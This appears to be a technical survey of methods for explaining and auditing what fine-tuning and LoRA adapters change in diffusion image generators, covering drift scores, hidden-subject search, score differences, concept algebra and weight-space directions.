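DreamBooth is a common way to fine-tune a model on one subject, such as a particular dog, using three to five pictures. It ties the dog to a word that rarely appears in ordinary prompts (Laria, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2024, *Assessing Open-world Forgetting in Generative Image Model Customization*). Captions of everyday photographs will almost never contain that word, so the output shift averaged over them barely reflects what the model learned about the dog.

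When the word is known, its effect can be separated from everything else fine-tuning did. The analyst measures one shift with the word in every prompt and another with the same prompts without it, then subtracts:

$$\mathbf{s}_{\text{word}} = \mathbf{s}_{\text{with}} - \mathbf{s}_{\text{without}}$$

If the shift is (0.2, 0.9) with the word and (0.2, 0.1) without it, the word accounts for the difference, (0, 0.8). The first entry cancels because that change happens either way. If the uploader has omitted or disguised the word, someone has to search for a prompt that has the same effect.

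### Damage to unrelated concepts

The 2024 study fine-tuned models on ten subjects, with five pictures of each, and compared them with the base model on 10,000 prompts that people had written for Stable Diffusion. Most of the prompts were unrelated to the subjects. Most pairs of pictures made with the same prompt and seed were still similar, but in a long tail of pairs the content, colours and composition had all changed. Some of the fine-tuned models' pictures no longer matched their prompts.

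DriftScope (July 2026), from the same research group, extends this work to models that have been trained to forget something, such as nudity. Laria and colleagues used the sparse autoencoder method of Bohacek and colleagues. For each learned concept k, they averaged the activations over pictures from 10,000 prompts and computed a drift score:

$$\omega(k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(\bar z_k^{\,\text{adapted}} - \bar z_k^{\,\text{base}}\right)}}$$

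A score of 0.5 means no change, and 0.9 means the average activation rose by about 2.2. Comparing the base model with itself gave scores close to 0.5, but the scores for most of the adapted models had heavy tails reaching towards 0 and 1. These tails appeared whether training had added or removed a concept.

These scores are also averages over prompts, so a concept that becomes more common for some prompts and less common for others can still score 0.5. But because each learned concept has its own score, they can reveal changes that a short list of words leaves in the residual.

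To test whether the changes affected recognisable things, Laria and colleagues had each model generate 240 images of every class in a standard image collection. They averaged the CLIP embeddings of the images in each class, then assigned real test photographs to the class with the nearest average. If a model starts to draw frogs badly, photographs of real frogs should become harder to match to its frog average.

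One of the models had been trained to forget nudity with SPM, which adds small modules that suppress a concept. Its accuracy on one class of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, fell by 18.9 percentage points. Yet the FID, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of images are, was only 3.6 between its images and the base model's. Another method, EraseDiff, left the model nearly unusable, with an FID of 322 and a worst accuracy drop of 91.9 points.

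The formula for FID explains why it can miss such damage:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \boldsymbol\mu_1 - \boldsymbol\mu_2 \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

The **μ**s are the average features of the two image sets, and the Σs are their covariance matrices. The first term is the squared length of a shift vector, computed with a different encoder. If 1% of the pictures move by one unit and the rest don't move, the average moves by 0.01 and this term is only 0.0001. The shift vector that FineXL explains also understates changes that affect few pictures.

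The 18.9-point drop needs some caution because it is the worst result among ten classes, and because accuracy on frogs can fall when the model's average bird moves closer to real frogs. Repeating the test on the base model with new seeds would show how large the worst drop can be by chance alone. The evidence for DreamBooth is less direct. For models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, accuracy on a collection of flower photographs fell by an average of 2.9 points, with a standard deviation of 12.2. This spread is between models fine-tuned on different subjects, so it mainly shows that some fine-tunes do more damage than others, although Laria and colleagues take it as a sign that a few classes lost a lot of accuracy while most did not.

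Work on erasing concepts also finds that the damage is uneven. In *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026), after an existing method removed the cartoon dog Snoopy from a model, the FID was 8.56 for pictures of Spongebob, 6.07 for "legislator", 5.72 for Mickey and 2.32 for "dog". A user who checked only the subjects most like Snoopy would probably have tested dogs and skipped legislators. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) benchmarks effects on neighbouring concepts, but only for objects and attributes that software can check, such as size, colour and material.

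### Searching for the words that changed

Nobody can test every word by generating pictures, so DriftScope searches for the words to which the two models respond most differently. It compares their cross-attention maps. Cross-attention is the part of an image generator that connects the prompt to the picture, and each word's map records how strongly each region of the picture draws on that word. The search works as follows:

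1. Start from a template with a gap, such as "a photo of a ___".
2. Have a language model fill the gap. A few adjustable vectors placed before the template influence its choice.
3. Run the completed prompt through both image models with the same starting noise, but only for the first four denoising steps, which settle the broad content of the picture.
4. Add up the absolute differences between the two models' attention maps.
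5. Adjust the vectors so that the next word produces a larger difference, and repeat.

For a prompt p, the quantity to maximise is

$$D(p) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{\ell}\left\lVert A^{(\ell)}_{\text{base}}(p, z_s) - A^{(\ell)}_{\text{adapted}}(p, z_s)\right\rVert_1$$

where A is the set of attention maps in layer ℓ and the z's are S different samples of starting noise. Laria and colleagues ran the search 100 times on each of five templates and kept the five words that came up most often. They also reversed it to find words whose maps barely changed.

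For the SPM model with nudity erased, the high-drift words were "body", "woman", "baby", "goddess" and "sheet", and the low-drift words were "car", "war", "dog", "boat" and "battle". To check these groupings, Laria and colleagues generated 100 pictures of each word with both models and computed the average CLIP similarity between matching pictures, which is lower when the pictures changed more.

| Adapted model | High-drift words | Low-drift words |
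|---|---|---|
| SPM, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| ESD (another erasure method), Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| DreamBooth, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| DreamBooth, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| DreamBooth, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The search separated the words well for SPM but hardly at all for DreamBooth, which is closer to what most people upload. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, there was no difference in similarity. For a version of that model fine-tuned on a lighthouse, the top five words for high drift and for low drift both included "girl", "man" and "face". DriftScope's words are therefore useful suggestions for what to test, but they have to be checked against the pictures.

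### Content that no short phrase names

FineXL's list contains adjectives and short phrases. These can describe a moustache, which its test on faces tracked, but they may not identify a particular person. If someone fine-tunes a model on a neighbour's face, a vision-language model might propose "brown hair", "narrow nose" and "middle-aged", which could all be correct and still fit thousands of people. Adding the neighbour's name would not help either, because CLIP's text encoder was presumably never trained on that name paired with their picture.

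Yuan and colleagues instead define such a concept with a small set of example pictures, and count it as present if the model can make recognisable pictures that match them. Their method, PAIA, compares how the base and fine-tuned models remove noise from the examples, so it does not need the trigger word. It was right more than 90% of the time on 690 models from CivitAI. But it can only check for people and characters that somebody has thought to look for.

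A concept vector for the weighted sum can also be built from example pictures. One would subtract the average embedding of pictures of other people from the average embedding of pictures of the person, and label the result "the person in these pictures". Its weight on ordinary portrait prompts would show how much that person's face has leaked into pictures of other people. An encoder trained to recognise faces would be better than CLIP at telling two private people apart.

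### Finding what an adapter was trained on

SCOPE is a method for finding an adapter's hidden subject without its name, trigger word or example pictures. Qiu and colleagues published it in October 2026. It begins with the adapter's own parameters. A LoRA adapter adds BA to a layer's matrix, and this addition responds to some inputs much more than to others. For an input **z**, the size of the response is given by

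$$\lVert BA\,\mathbf{z}\rVert^2 = \sum_j \sigma_j^2\,(\mathbf{v}_j\cdot\mathbf{z})^2$$

The **v**s are input directions at right angles to one another, and each σ measures how strongly the layer responds to its direction. If the two strengths are 3 and 1, an input of length 1 along the first direction changes the layer's output by 3, and one along the second changes it by 1. An input at right angles to both has no effect. Every training picture shows the same subject, so Qiu and colleagues expect the text that goes with that subject to line up with the strongest directions.

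SCOPE takes the two strongest directions at each place where the adapter acts on text. It scores a piece of text by multiplying its squared cosines with the two directions, so text must match both to score high. For example, squared cosines of 0.3 and 0.3 give 0.09, while 0.6 and 0.01 give 0.006. An evolutionary search then combines words, joined-up word fragments and common phrases into prompts, keeps those with the highest scores, and varies them for 100 generations, all without generating images.

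In the second stage, both models generate images from the best prompts, using five matched seeds. SCOPE drops a prompt if the adapted model's images are less similar to one another than the base model's are. It ranks the remaining prompts mainly by how similar their adapted-model images are to those from the other remaining prompts, and to a lesser extent by how much they differ from the base model's images.

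To test SCOPE, Qiu and colleagues measured the average cosine distance between the pictures generated from the winning prompt and the average embedding of reference pictures of the hidden subject. They compared SCOPE with VisDiff, DriftScope, CompCon and two prompt optimisers, DPO-Diff-EPO and PEZ. They altered DPO-Diff-EPO to look for prompts on which the two models' pictures differ most. They gave PEZ pictures of the subject, which was a large advantage.

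| Method | Average | Real people | Invented people | Anime characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOPE | 0.114 | 0.078 | 0.178 | 0.123 |
| PEZ (given pictures of the subject) | 0.183 | 0.171 | 0.196 | 0.190 |
| VisDiff | 0.383 | 0.396 | 0.333 | 0.393 |
| DriftScope | 0.435 | 0.451 | 0.437 | 0.416 |
| CompCon | 0.475 | 0.543 | 0.462 | 0.404 |
| DPO-Diff-EPO | 0.509 | 0.552 | 0.449 | 0.490 |

Even the right prompt would not give a distance of zero, because pictures of the same subject vary. In a separate test on adapters trained to evade SCOPE, the creator's trigger prompt had an average distance of 0.153 and SCOPE's prompt 0.162. SCOPE had a much larger distance, 0.393, when it drew its candidate prompts from a general vocabulary without using the adapter's parameters. VisDiff did about as well, and DriftScope and CompCon did worse.

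The largest visible change need not be what the adapter was trained for. The method that looked only for the largest difference came last, and removing the comparison with the base model's pictures from SCOPE's ranking raised its average distance only from 0.114 to 0.119. An adapter trained on one face may also change lighting, backgrounds or the way the model draws crowds, and an unusual prompt may bring out those side effects more strongly than the face. This doesn't count much against DriftScope and CompCon, which look for changes of any kind, because a user who wants to know what an adapter does to their pictures needs to know about the side effects too.

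SCOPE is weaker on subjects that most resemble private people, and the invented people are the closest match because no model had been trained on them before. When their adapters used a random string as the trigger instead of a readable name, the average distance rose from 0.178 to 0.292 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 0.212 to 0.358 on the larger SDXL. Qiu and colleagues treat anything above 0.3 as a failure to match. They also used the same CLIP encoder to choose the prompts and judge the results, which may make SCOPE look better than it is.

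The winning prompts are not readable explanations. For example, the prompt for an invented woman called Elise Rowan included "elise", "rowan" and "elsanne", and a user would learn little from it without the pictures.

### Finding prompts on which two models diverge

CompCon returns a readable description of the prompts that cause a difference. Dunlap and colleagues designed it to compare separately trained models, but it can also compare a fine-tuned model with its base:

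1. Both models draw three pictures for each prompt, and a vision-language model lists features that are more common in the first model's pictures, such as flames.
2. CLIP checks each feature on every prompt. A prompt counts as diverging if the first model's pictures match "flames" clearly better than the second model's do.
3. A language model reads 25 diverging prompts and 25 others, and describes what only the diverging ones have in common, perhaps strong emotion.
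4. It writes 25 new prompts that fit the description but don't mention flames. Both models draw them, and CLIP checks the pictures.
5. The results go back into the pool for another round. CompCon keeps the description whose new prompts diverged most often.

On the benchmark of 60 simulated differences, the best description of the prompts scored 0.59 out of 1 after one round and 0.64 after five. Comparing word frequencies in the two groups of prompts scored 0.40. Finding the features cost about 50 cents in GPT-4o calls, and each further round cost 2 cents per feature. CompCon also found that Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew African American people more often than another model when the prompt mentioned a media profession. Finding features that fine-tuning has removed would require running CompCon a second time with the models swapped.

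CompCon's weak point is its first step, because it never searches for the cause of a feature that none of the starting prompts brings out. A language model is also unlikely to produce a random trigger string. This probably explains much of CompCon's poor result in SCOPE's test, where it started with generic prompts.

PromptSplit (Lotfian, Jalali and Farnia, 2026) finds groups of prompts without describing them. It measures how similar two prompts are and how similar the resulting pictures are, then multiplies the two similarities, so two pictures count as close only if their prompts are also similar. It then looks for clusters that are common in one model's output and rare in the other's. In a test with 20 prompts for pictures of digits, the researchers swapped colour and greyscale on ten of them, and PromptSplit identified those ten. When they compared two image generators on nine occupations,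 the pictures differed most for nurses and only slightly for judges.

### Separate weights for each group of prompts

These searches can supply the probe prompts that an ordinary caption collection lacks. The analyst can generate as many new prompts as needed from CompCon's description, fit DriftScope's words into ordinary sentences, and put SCOPE's string in front of ordinary captions. The analyst then measures a shift for each group of prompts and decomposes every shift with the same concept vectors. Building the vectors from the probe prompts, as FineXL usually does, would give "vivid" a slightly different meaning in each group.

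Suppose an adapter draws in watercolour when it sees its trigger word, and makes emotional scenes much more vivid:

| Prompts | Share of all prompts | Weight on "vivid" | Weight on "watercolour" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 0.05 | 0 |
| With the trigger word | 5% | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Emotional | 5% | 0.80 | 0 |
| All together | 100% | 0.09 | 0.045 |

The last row is the average of the others, weighted by their shares, as always with least squares and fixed concept vectors. Someone who saw only that row would think the adapter barely did anything. The shares are also arbitrary once a search has supplied some of the prompts. If the analyst had used twice as many emotional prompts and correspondingly fewer ordinary ones, the overall weight on "vivid" would have been about 0.13 for the same adapter. Separate weights for each group don't depend on the shares, and users can look up the group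 that resembles their own prompts.

The searches pick prompts on which the models differ a lot, and some of that difference is due to chance. Measuring the shift on the same pictures used to select the prompts will make the weights too large, so the final measurement needs new seeds and, where possible, new prompts from the same group. Each group also needs its own noise control and enough prompts for a stable average, so reporting three or four groups well is better than splitting the prompts into twenty.

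## Decomposing the change inside a diffusion model

A shift vector can only contain what the image encoder captures, and CLIP's text and image directions for the same concept only partly agree. Anyone with the parameters of both the original and fine-tuned generators can do without this outside encoder and decompose the change in quantities the generator uses, such as its noise predictions, prompt embeddings, and parameters.

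### What a difference in noise predictions measures

At each step of generation, a diffusion model takes a noisy picture and predicts the noise in it. If the original and fine-tuned models get the same noisy picture and prompt, the difference between their predictions shows how fine-tuning changed that step. This difference has an exact probabilistic meaning.

The score of a picture is the gradient of its log probability, ∇ log p(**x**). It is an arrow that points towards the small change that would make the picture more probable fastest. To connect it with noise, write a noisy picture as

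$$\mathbf{x}_t = \alpha_t \mathbf{x}_0 + \sigma_t \boldsymbol\epsilon$$

where **x**₀ is the clean picture, **ε** is random noise, and α and σ depend on the noise level t. For a known clean picture, **x**ₜ follows a normal distribution around αₜ**x**₀, so

$$\nabla \log p(\mathbf{x}_t \mid \mathbf{x}_0) = -\frac{\mathbf{x}_t - \alpha_t \mathbf{x}_0}{\sigma_t^2} = -\frac{\boldsymbol\epsilon}{\sigma_t}$$

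Many clean pictures could lie beneath the same noisy one. The score of the noisy picture is the average of this expression over all of them, weighted by how probable each one is given **x**ₜ. A network that learns to predict noise with the smallest squared error learns the same average of **ε**. Its prediction is therefore −σₜ times the score, and subtracting one model's prediction from the other's gives

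$$\hat{\boldsymbol\epsilon}_{\text{fine-tuned}}(\mathbf{x}_t) - \hat{\boldsymbol\epsilon}_{\text{base}}(\mathbf{x}_t) = -\sigma_t\, \nabla \log \frac{p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(\mathbf{x}_t)}{p_{\text{base}}(\mathbf{x}_t)}$$

So the difference shows which changes to the noisy picture would make it more typical of the fine-tuned model and less typical of the base model. The equation is exact only for perfectly trained networks. It also applies only to raw predictions, so the comparison should leave out classifier-free guidance, which most generators use to exaggerate the effect of the prompt.

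Flow-matching models predict a velocity instead of noise, but at a given noise level the difference in velocity is proportional to the difference in predicted noise. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) uses this kind of difference to switch the lights in a scene on and off. It runs one adapter at a positive and a negative scale and derives a direction from the two results.

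Another way to get the difference in scores is to train one classifier to estimate the ratio of the two probabilities, then take the gradient of the ratio's logarithm. *DiffRatio* (2025) does this to train fast image generators, because subtracting the score estimates of two separately trained networks accumulates the errors of both. In principle, the classifier could learn from the two models' pictures when their parameters are unavailable.

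### When concept contributions add up

The concept vector for "vivid" in this space is the base model's prediction with "vivid" in the prompt minus its prediction without it. As *An Overview of Diffusion Models* (2024) explains, Bayes' rule splits the score for a prompted picture into the unprompted score and a guidance term, which for "vivid" is the gradient of the log probability that the picture is vivid.

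Let pᵢ be the distribution of the base model's pictures when concept i is in the prompt. The contributions add exactly at noise level t if

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(\mathbf{x}_t)}{p_{\text{base}}(\mathbf{x}_t)} = \sum_i w_i \log\frac{p_i(\mathbf{x}_t)}{p_{\text{base}}(\mathbf{x}_t)} + \text{constant}$$

because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, and the constant disappears.

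A toy case in *Score identity Distillation* (2024) satisfies this condition at every noise level. Suppose a picture is a single number, normally distributed with variance 1, and fine-tuning shifts the mean by θ. After adding noise of variance σ², the scores before and after fine-tuning differ by θ/(1 + σ²). If θ is 0.9, with 0.6 from "vivid" and 0.3 from "abstract", the two concepts contribute 0.6/(1 + σ²) and 0.3/(1 + σ²). Both contributions shrink as noise increases, but they always add up to the full difference and keep the ratio of two to one.

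In general, however, a log ratio that is a sum for clean pictures need not remain one after noise is added. The ratio for a noisy picture is an average over the clean pictures that the base model could have started from:

$$\frac{p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(\mathbf{x}_t)}{p_{\text{base}}(\mathbf{x}_t)} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\!\left[\frac{p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(\mathbf{x}_0)}{p_{\text{base}}(\mathbf{x}_0)} \,\middle|\, \mathbf{x}_t\right]$$

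Suppose the clean ratio is a product of one factor for "vivid" and another for "abstract", so its logarithm is a sum. The average of the product equals the product of the averages only if the two factors are uncorrelated among the clean pictures that could have produced **x**ₜ when noise was added.

For example, suppose the base model draws only plain pictures and pictures that are both vivid and abstract. Each concept doubles the odds of the second kind, and fine-tuning on both quadruples them. For clean pictures the factors multiply perfectly, since 2 × 2 = 4. Now let q be the probability that a given noisy picture is of the second kind. Up to a constant, the true ratio is 1 + 3q, while the product of the separate ratios is (1 + q)². The gradients of their logarithms are both multiples of the gradient of q:

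| Probability q | True multiple | Sum of the two concepts |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.33 |
| near 1 | 0.75 | 1 |

The sum is a third too small for noisy pictures that are almost certainly plain, and a third too large for those that are almost certainly vivid and abstract. An identity in *A unified perspective on fine-tuning and sampling with diffusion and flow models* (2026) helps explain these errors. Up to a scale factor, the score of a noisy picture is the average score of the clean pictures that could have produced it. Each model weights those clean pictures by its own probabilities, so adding the clean scores and then averaging gives a different result from averaging each score separately and then adding.

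The error may be tolerable in practice. *Diffusion Blend* (2025) lets users combine several training goals at generation time, and its results closely match those of models fine-tuned for each combination. But this comparison only tests how well the pictures meet the goals, and the weights could still be far off when the pictures are nearly right.

Adding scores describes a different change from adding average embeddings, because it multiplies probabilities and so favours pictures that are both vivid and abstract. For a mixture of vivid pictures and abstract ones, the difference in scores is still a weighted sum, but the weights vary between noisy pictures. A noisy picture with a 90% chance of belonging to the vivid group and a 10% chance of belonging to the abstract group has weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Fitting weights for each noisy picture can therefore help distinguish a mixture from a change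 towards pictures that are both vivid and abstract.

### Concept Algebra

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models*, treat a concept as a subspace of the score, meaning a set of directions and all their combinations. "Style" is one concept in this sense, and "Cubist" and "Baroque" are two of its values. To change the style of a picture of a mathematician, the method works as follows at every step of generation:

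1. Compute the model's predictions for prompts that differ only in style, such as "a mathematician in Art Deco style".
2. Subtract one of these predictions from the others. The differences span the style subspace.
3. Remove the part of the original prompt's prediction that lies in this subspace.
4. Replace it with the corresponding part of the prediction for the new style.

A concept with L possible values needs at most L − 1 directions, so two prompts are enough for a concept with two values. For style, Wang and colleagues used a list of 28 styles and kept only the strongest directions.

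The method assumes causal separability, meaning that a picture can be split into a part that depends on the first concept, a part that depends on the second, and a remainder, each generated independently. The picture's probability is then the product of the parts' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum and the scores add. The example with q illustrates why this has to hold at every noise level in a diffusion model.

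Sex and species are not separable, because a male deer has antlers and a man does not. When Wang and colleagues computed a direction for sex from "a buck on the grass" and "a doe on the grass", it failed to turn a picture of a nurse into one of a male nurse. Directions for styles could fail in the same way. "Abstract" removes the features of a portrait that "wrinkled" would alter, so no fixed part of the picture depends on "wrinkled" alone.

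In a test of Concept Algebra, ten people compared pictures for 49 unusual combinations, such as a nuclear power plant in Baroque style. They preferred Concept Algebra 48% of the time, direct prompting 16% of the time, and a method that adds the style's score without restricting it to a subspace another 16%. They rejected all three in the remaining 20%. So the words in a style prompt seem to affect more than style, which is a problem for any concept vector that uses the whole difference between two predictions.

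Adding scores is different from mixing pictures. In another experiment, the researchers set the sex part of the score to the average of its values for "a male nurse" and "a female nurse", and the model generated androgynous figures rather than a mix of men and women.

### Concept Lancet and Conceptor

Concept Algebra replaces a concept without measuring how much of it was present. *Concept Lancet* (Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) measures this amount, because an edit that is too weak leaves the old content visible and one that is too strong spoils the rest of the picture. To turn a cat into a dog, it estimates how much "cat" the original image contains and replaces it with the same amount of "dog".

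A vision-language model first lists the concepts in the picture and prompt. For each one, a language model writes about 30 descriptions, and the generator's text encoder averages them into a vector. The full collection has 5,078 concepts. To work with scores instead of text embeddings, the method feeds each averaged vector to the generator as if it were a prompt and uses the resulting noise prediction. It then fits a sparse sum with a Lasso-type penalty:

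$$\mathbf{v} = w_{\text{cat}}\mathbf{d}_{\text{cat}} + w_{\text{grass}}\mathbf{d}_{\text{grass}} + \dots + \mathbf{r}$$

Here **v** is the text embedding or noise prediction for the original picture. The edit replaces **d**_cat with **d**_dog and keeps all the weights and the residual **r**. Anything not described by the concepts therefore goes back into the picture unchanged, so a large residual does less harm in an edit than in an explanation.

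With one editing system, this reduced LPIPS, a measure of visual difference from the original picture, from 0.274 to 0.120. The CLIP similarity between the edited region and the target text rose only from 20.8 to 21.1 on a scale of 100, so the main benefit was preserving the rest of the picture. The fit took 0.15 seconds of a 39-second edit. Luo and colleagues judged the weights by the quality of the edits and did not compare them with known amounts.

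Conceptor moves the decomposition to the generator's vocabulary. Chefer, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models*, take 100 pictures of a concept, such as "a president", and search for a weighted sum of tokens that can stand in for it in the prompt:

$$\mathbf{w}^* = \sum_{i=1}^{50} a_i \mathbf{w}_i, \qquad a_i \ge 0$$

Each **w**ᵢ is the vector of one of roughly 50,000 tokens. A small network assigns the amounts and learns to make **w**\* as useful as possible for removing noise from the 100 pictures. The method then keeps the 50 tokens with the largest amounts. For example, the tokens kept for "president" include "Obama" and "Trump", and a picture of a construction crane can depend on the token "stork".

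On 188 concepts, pictures generated from these sums had an average CLIP similarity of 86 out of 100 to the originals, compared with 79 for the prompt optimiser PEZ. But the sum enters at the start of the text encoder, and the processing after that is nonlinear, so doubling the amount of "Monet" in the sum doesn't necessarily make the picture twice as much like a Monet.

### From one model to two

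All three methods analyse a single model. Wang and colleagues come closest to using two models when they combine a base model with a version of it fine-tuned on pictures of a toy using DreamBooth. The fine-tuned model kept drawing the carpet from the training pictures, so they used its predictions only in the region of the toy and the base model's predictions elsewhere. This fixes the pictures but doesn't explain what fine-tuning changed.

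To explain a pair with a method like Concept Lancet, one would replace **v** with the difference between the two models' noise predictions, and use differences for the concept vectors too. One set of weights should then fit many noisy pictures at once:

$$\min_{\mathbf{w}} \sum_{j} \Big\lVert \Delta(\mathbf{x}_j) - \sum_i w_i\, \boldsymbol\delta_i(\mathbf{x}_j) \Big\rVert^2$$

Here Δ is the fine-tuned model's prediction minus the base model's, and **δ**ᵢ is the change in the base model's prediction from adding concept i to the prompt. A weight of 1 on "vivid" would mean fine-tuning changed the predictions as much as adding the word does.

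Both models must compress pictures the same way and use the same noise schedule, which is normally true of an adapter and its base. The noisy pictures should be made from both models' outputs, because the base model's pictures alone would rarely contain what fine-tuning added. With 30 concepts, each noisy picture requires 32 runs of the network, so 200 noisy pictures require 6,400 runs. Generating 64 pictures in 50 steps each with guidance takes the same number, because guidance requires two runs per step.

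It makes sense to fit high and low noise levels separately. Yuan and colleagues found that differences in prediction error revealed a learned subject best at high noise, when a picture's broad content takes shape, although the predictions also depend more on the prompt at that stage. Later steps refine texture, so a change like "grainy" may show up only at low noise.

The squared error raises a new problem because it gives every part of the picture equal weight. A slight change to a large sky can outweigh an obvious change to a small face. CLIP embeddings have biases too, but they at least respond to content and not just to area.

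Adapting Conceptor would mean searching for a weighted sum of tokens that, when added to the base model's prompt, makes its predictions match the fine-tuned model's. The change could then be read directly from the tokens. But this method can only explain changes that a prompt could have produced in the base model, so a new face or an unfamiliar brush technique would stay in the residual.

The same limit applies to *ELROND* (Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2026), which looks for directions without choosing words first. It generates 10,000 pictures from one prompt, calculates how the prompt's vector would have to change to move one picture towards another, and extracts the main directions from 10,000 such calculations. Moving the base model's picture towards the fine-tuned model's would adapt the method to a pair of models. But the calculation removes any difference that the prompt cannot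 control, and the remaining directions still need names.

### Directions among adapter weights

A LoRA adapter is the difference between two models' weights, so it could be decomposed without running either model. Individual parameters aren't labelled with concepts, but a large collection of labelled adapters can be used to find directions in weight space that are.

Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models*, trained about 65,000 rank-1 adapters for the same base model, each on pictures of one synthetic person. They wrote each adapter as a list of about 100,000 numbers and reduced the lists to the 1,000 directions in which they varied most. Every person had labels such as "male" or "chubby". For each label, least squares gave a direction **n** that separates adapters with the label from those without it, and adding a multiple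 of **n** to an adapter edits the person:

$$\boldsymbol\theta_{\text{edited}} = \boldsymbol\theta + a\,\mathbf{n}$$

After an edit to narrow the eyes, the face had a similarity of 0.72 to the original, compared with 0.52 when the prompt specified narrow eyes. For a change of gender, the figures were 0.45 and 0.39. Dravid and colleagues also applied up to three edits to one person, and in the examples every edit is visible and the face is still recognisable. They did not measure how far the combined change differed from the sum of the individual changes. The approach also worked on smaller collections of 120 dog breeds and 197 types of car.

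To explain a new adapter, one would reverse this process by subtracting the collection's average from the adapter and fitting the rest with the named directions. *Adapters as Data* (Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar on 8,192 of the same adapters. It ranked held-out adapters by how far each extended along a direction. The ranking worked best for "male" and "eyeglasses", which also gave the cleanest edits, and much less well for "oval face".

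The paper's main contribution is an autoencoder that converts adapters into a more robust code. Adding random noise at 75% of the normal spread turned most faces generated from the raw adapters into texture, whereas faces from equally disturbed codes stayed recognisable. A second version of the autoencoder could handle both rank-1 and rank-2 adapters, which is not possible with the raw parameter lists because their lengths differ. For editing, directions in the raw parameters worked about as well as directions in the codes.

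The new study fitted directions with 79,872 entries to only 5,734 adapters, so infinitely many directions reproduce the labels exactly. An editor can use any direction that works, but this is a problem for explanations because two equally good directions for "bald" could give a new adapter different weights. The 2024 study is less affected by this problem because it fitted directions with 1,000 entries to 65,000 adapters. However, Grävinghoff and colleagues report that those adapters cover only 9,256 distinct people, so they contain less independent information than 65,000 adapters of different people would. Attributes that often occur together, such as being male and having a beard, also get overlapping directions, although the overlap shrank as the collection grew.

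Adding the lists is not the same as adding the changes that the adapters make. The lists contain the matrices B and A separately, while the model uses their product, and

$$(B_1 + B_2)(A_1 + A_2) = B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1$$

If B and A were single numbers, 1 and 1 in one adapter and 2 and 3 in another, the separate changes would add up to 1 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 7, but adding the lists first would give (1 + 2) × (1 + 3) = 12. Two adapters with different lists can also have the same effect, since 2 × 3 = 1 × 6. Decomposing the products BA avoids both problems but makes the lists much longer.

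Even the products may differ between models that behave alike, just as the parameter updates differed between CLIP-type models trained with different seeds. Qiu and colleagues' method, SCOPE, needs no collection of adapters, but it searches for a hidden subject and does not measure named changes.

### Choosing where to decompose

| | Output embeddings | Scores | Adapter weights |
|---|---|---|---|
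| Access needed | Pictures from both models | Both networks | The adapter, plus thousands of labelled adapters for the same base model |
| Main cost | Generating the pictures | One network run per concept for each noisy picture | Training the collection; each new adapter then costs almost nothing |
| Source of names | Words or example pictures | Words in the base model's prompts | Labels of the training subjects |
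| Checking additivity | Compare joint and separate concept vectors | Make the same comparison at each noise level | Add directions, then generate and measure pictures |

Output embeddings are the only practical choice for a model available only through a website, and the easiest way to compare different kinds of generators. Adapter weights are a good choice for a platform that hosts many similar adapters and needs to screen new ones with little computation. But someone would first have to build a suitable collection of adapters, and neither study of adapter weights includes artistic styles.

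Scores are most promising as a second measurement for a user who has both models. They avoid the mismatch between CLIP's text and image encoders, and the user can easily test additivity by comparing the base model's response to "vivid and abstract" with the sum of its responses to each word, on the same noisy pictures that the explanation uses. If FineXL gives "glossy" a large weight and the scores give it almost none, the word may come from CLIP's mismatch, or the gloss may cover too small an area to affect the squared error. To help decide which, the user can add "glossy" to the base model's prompts and see what changes.
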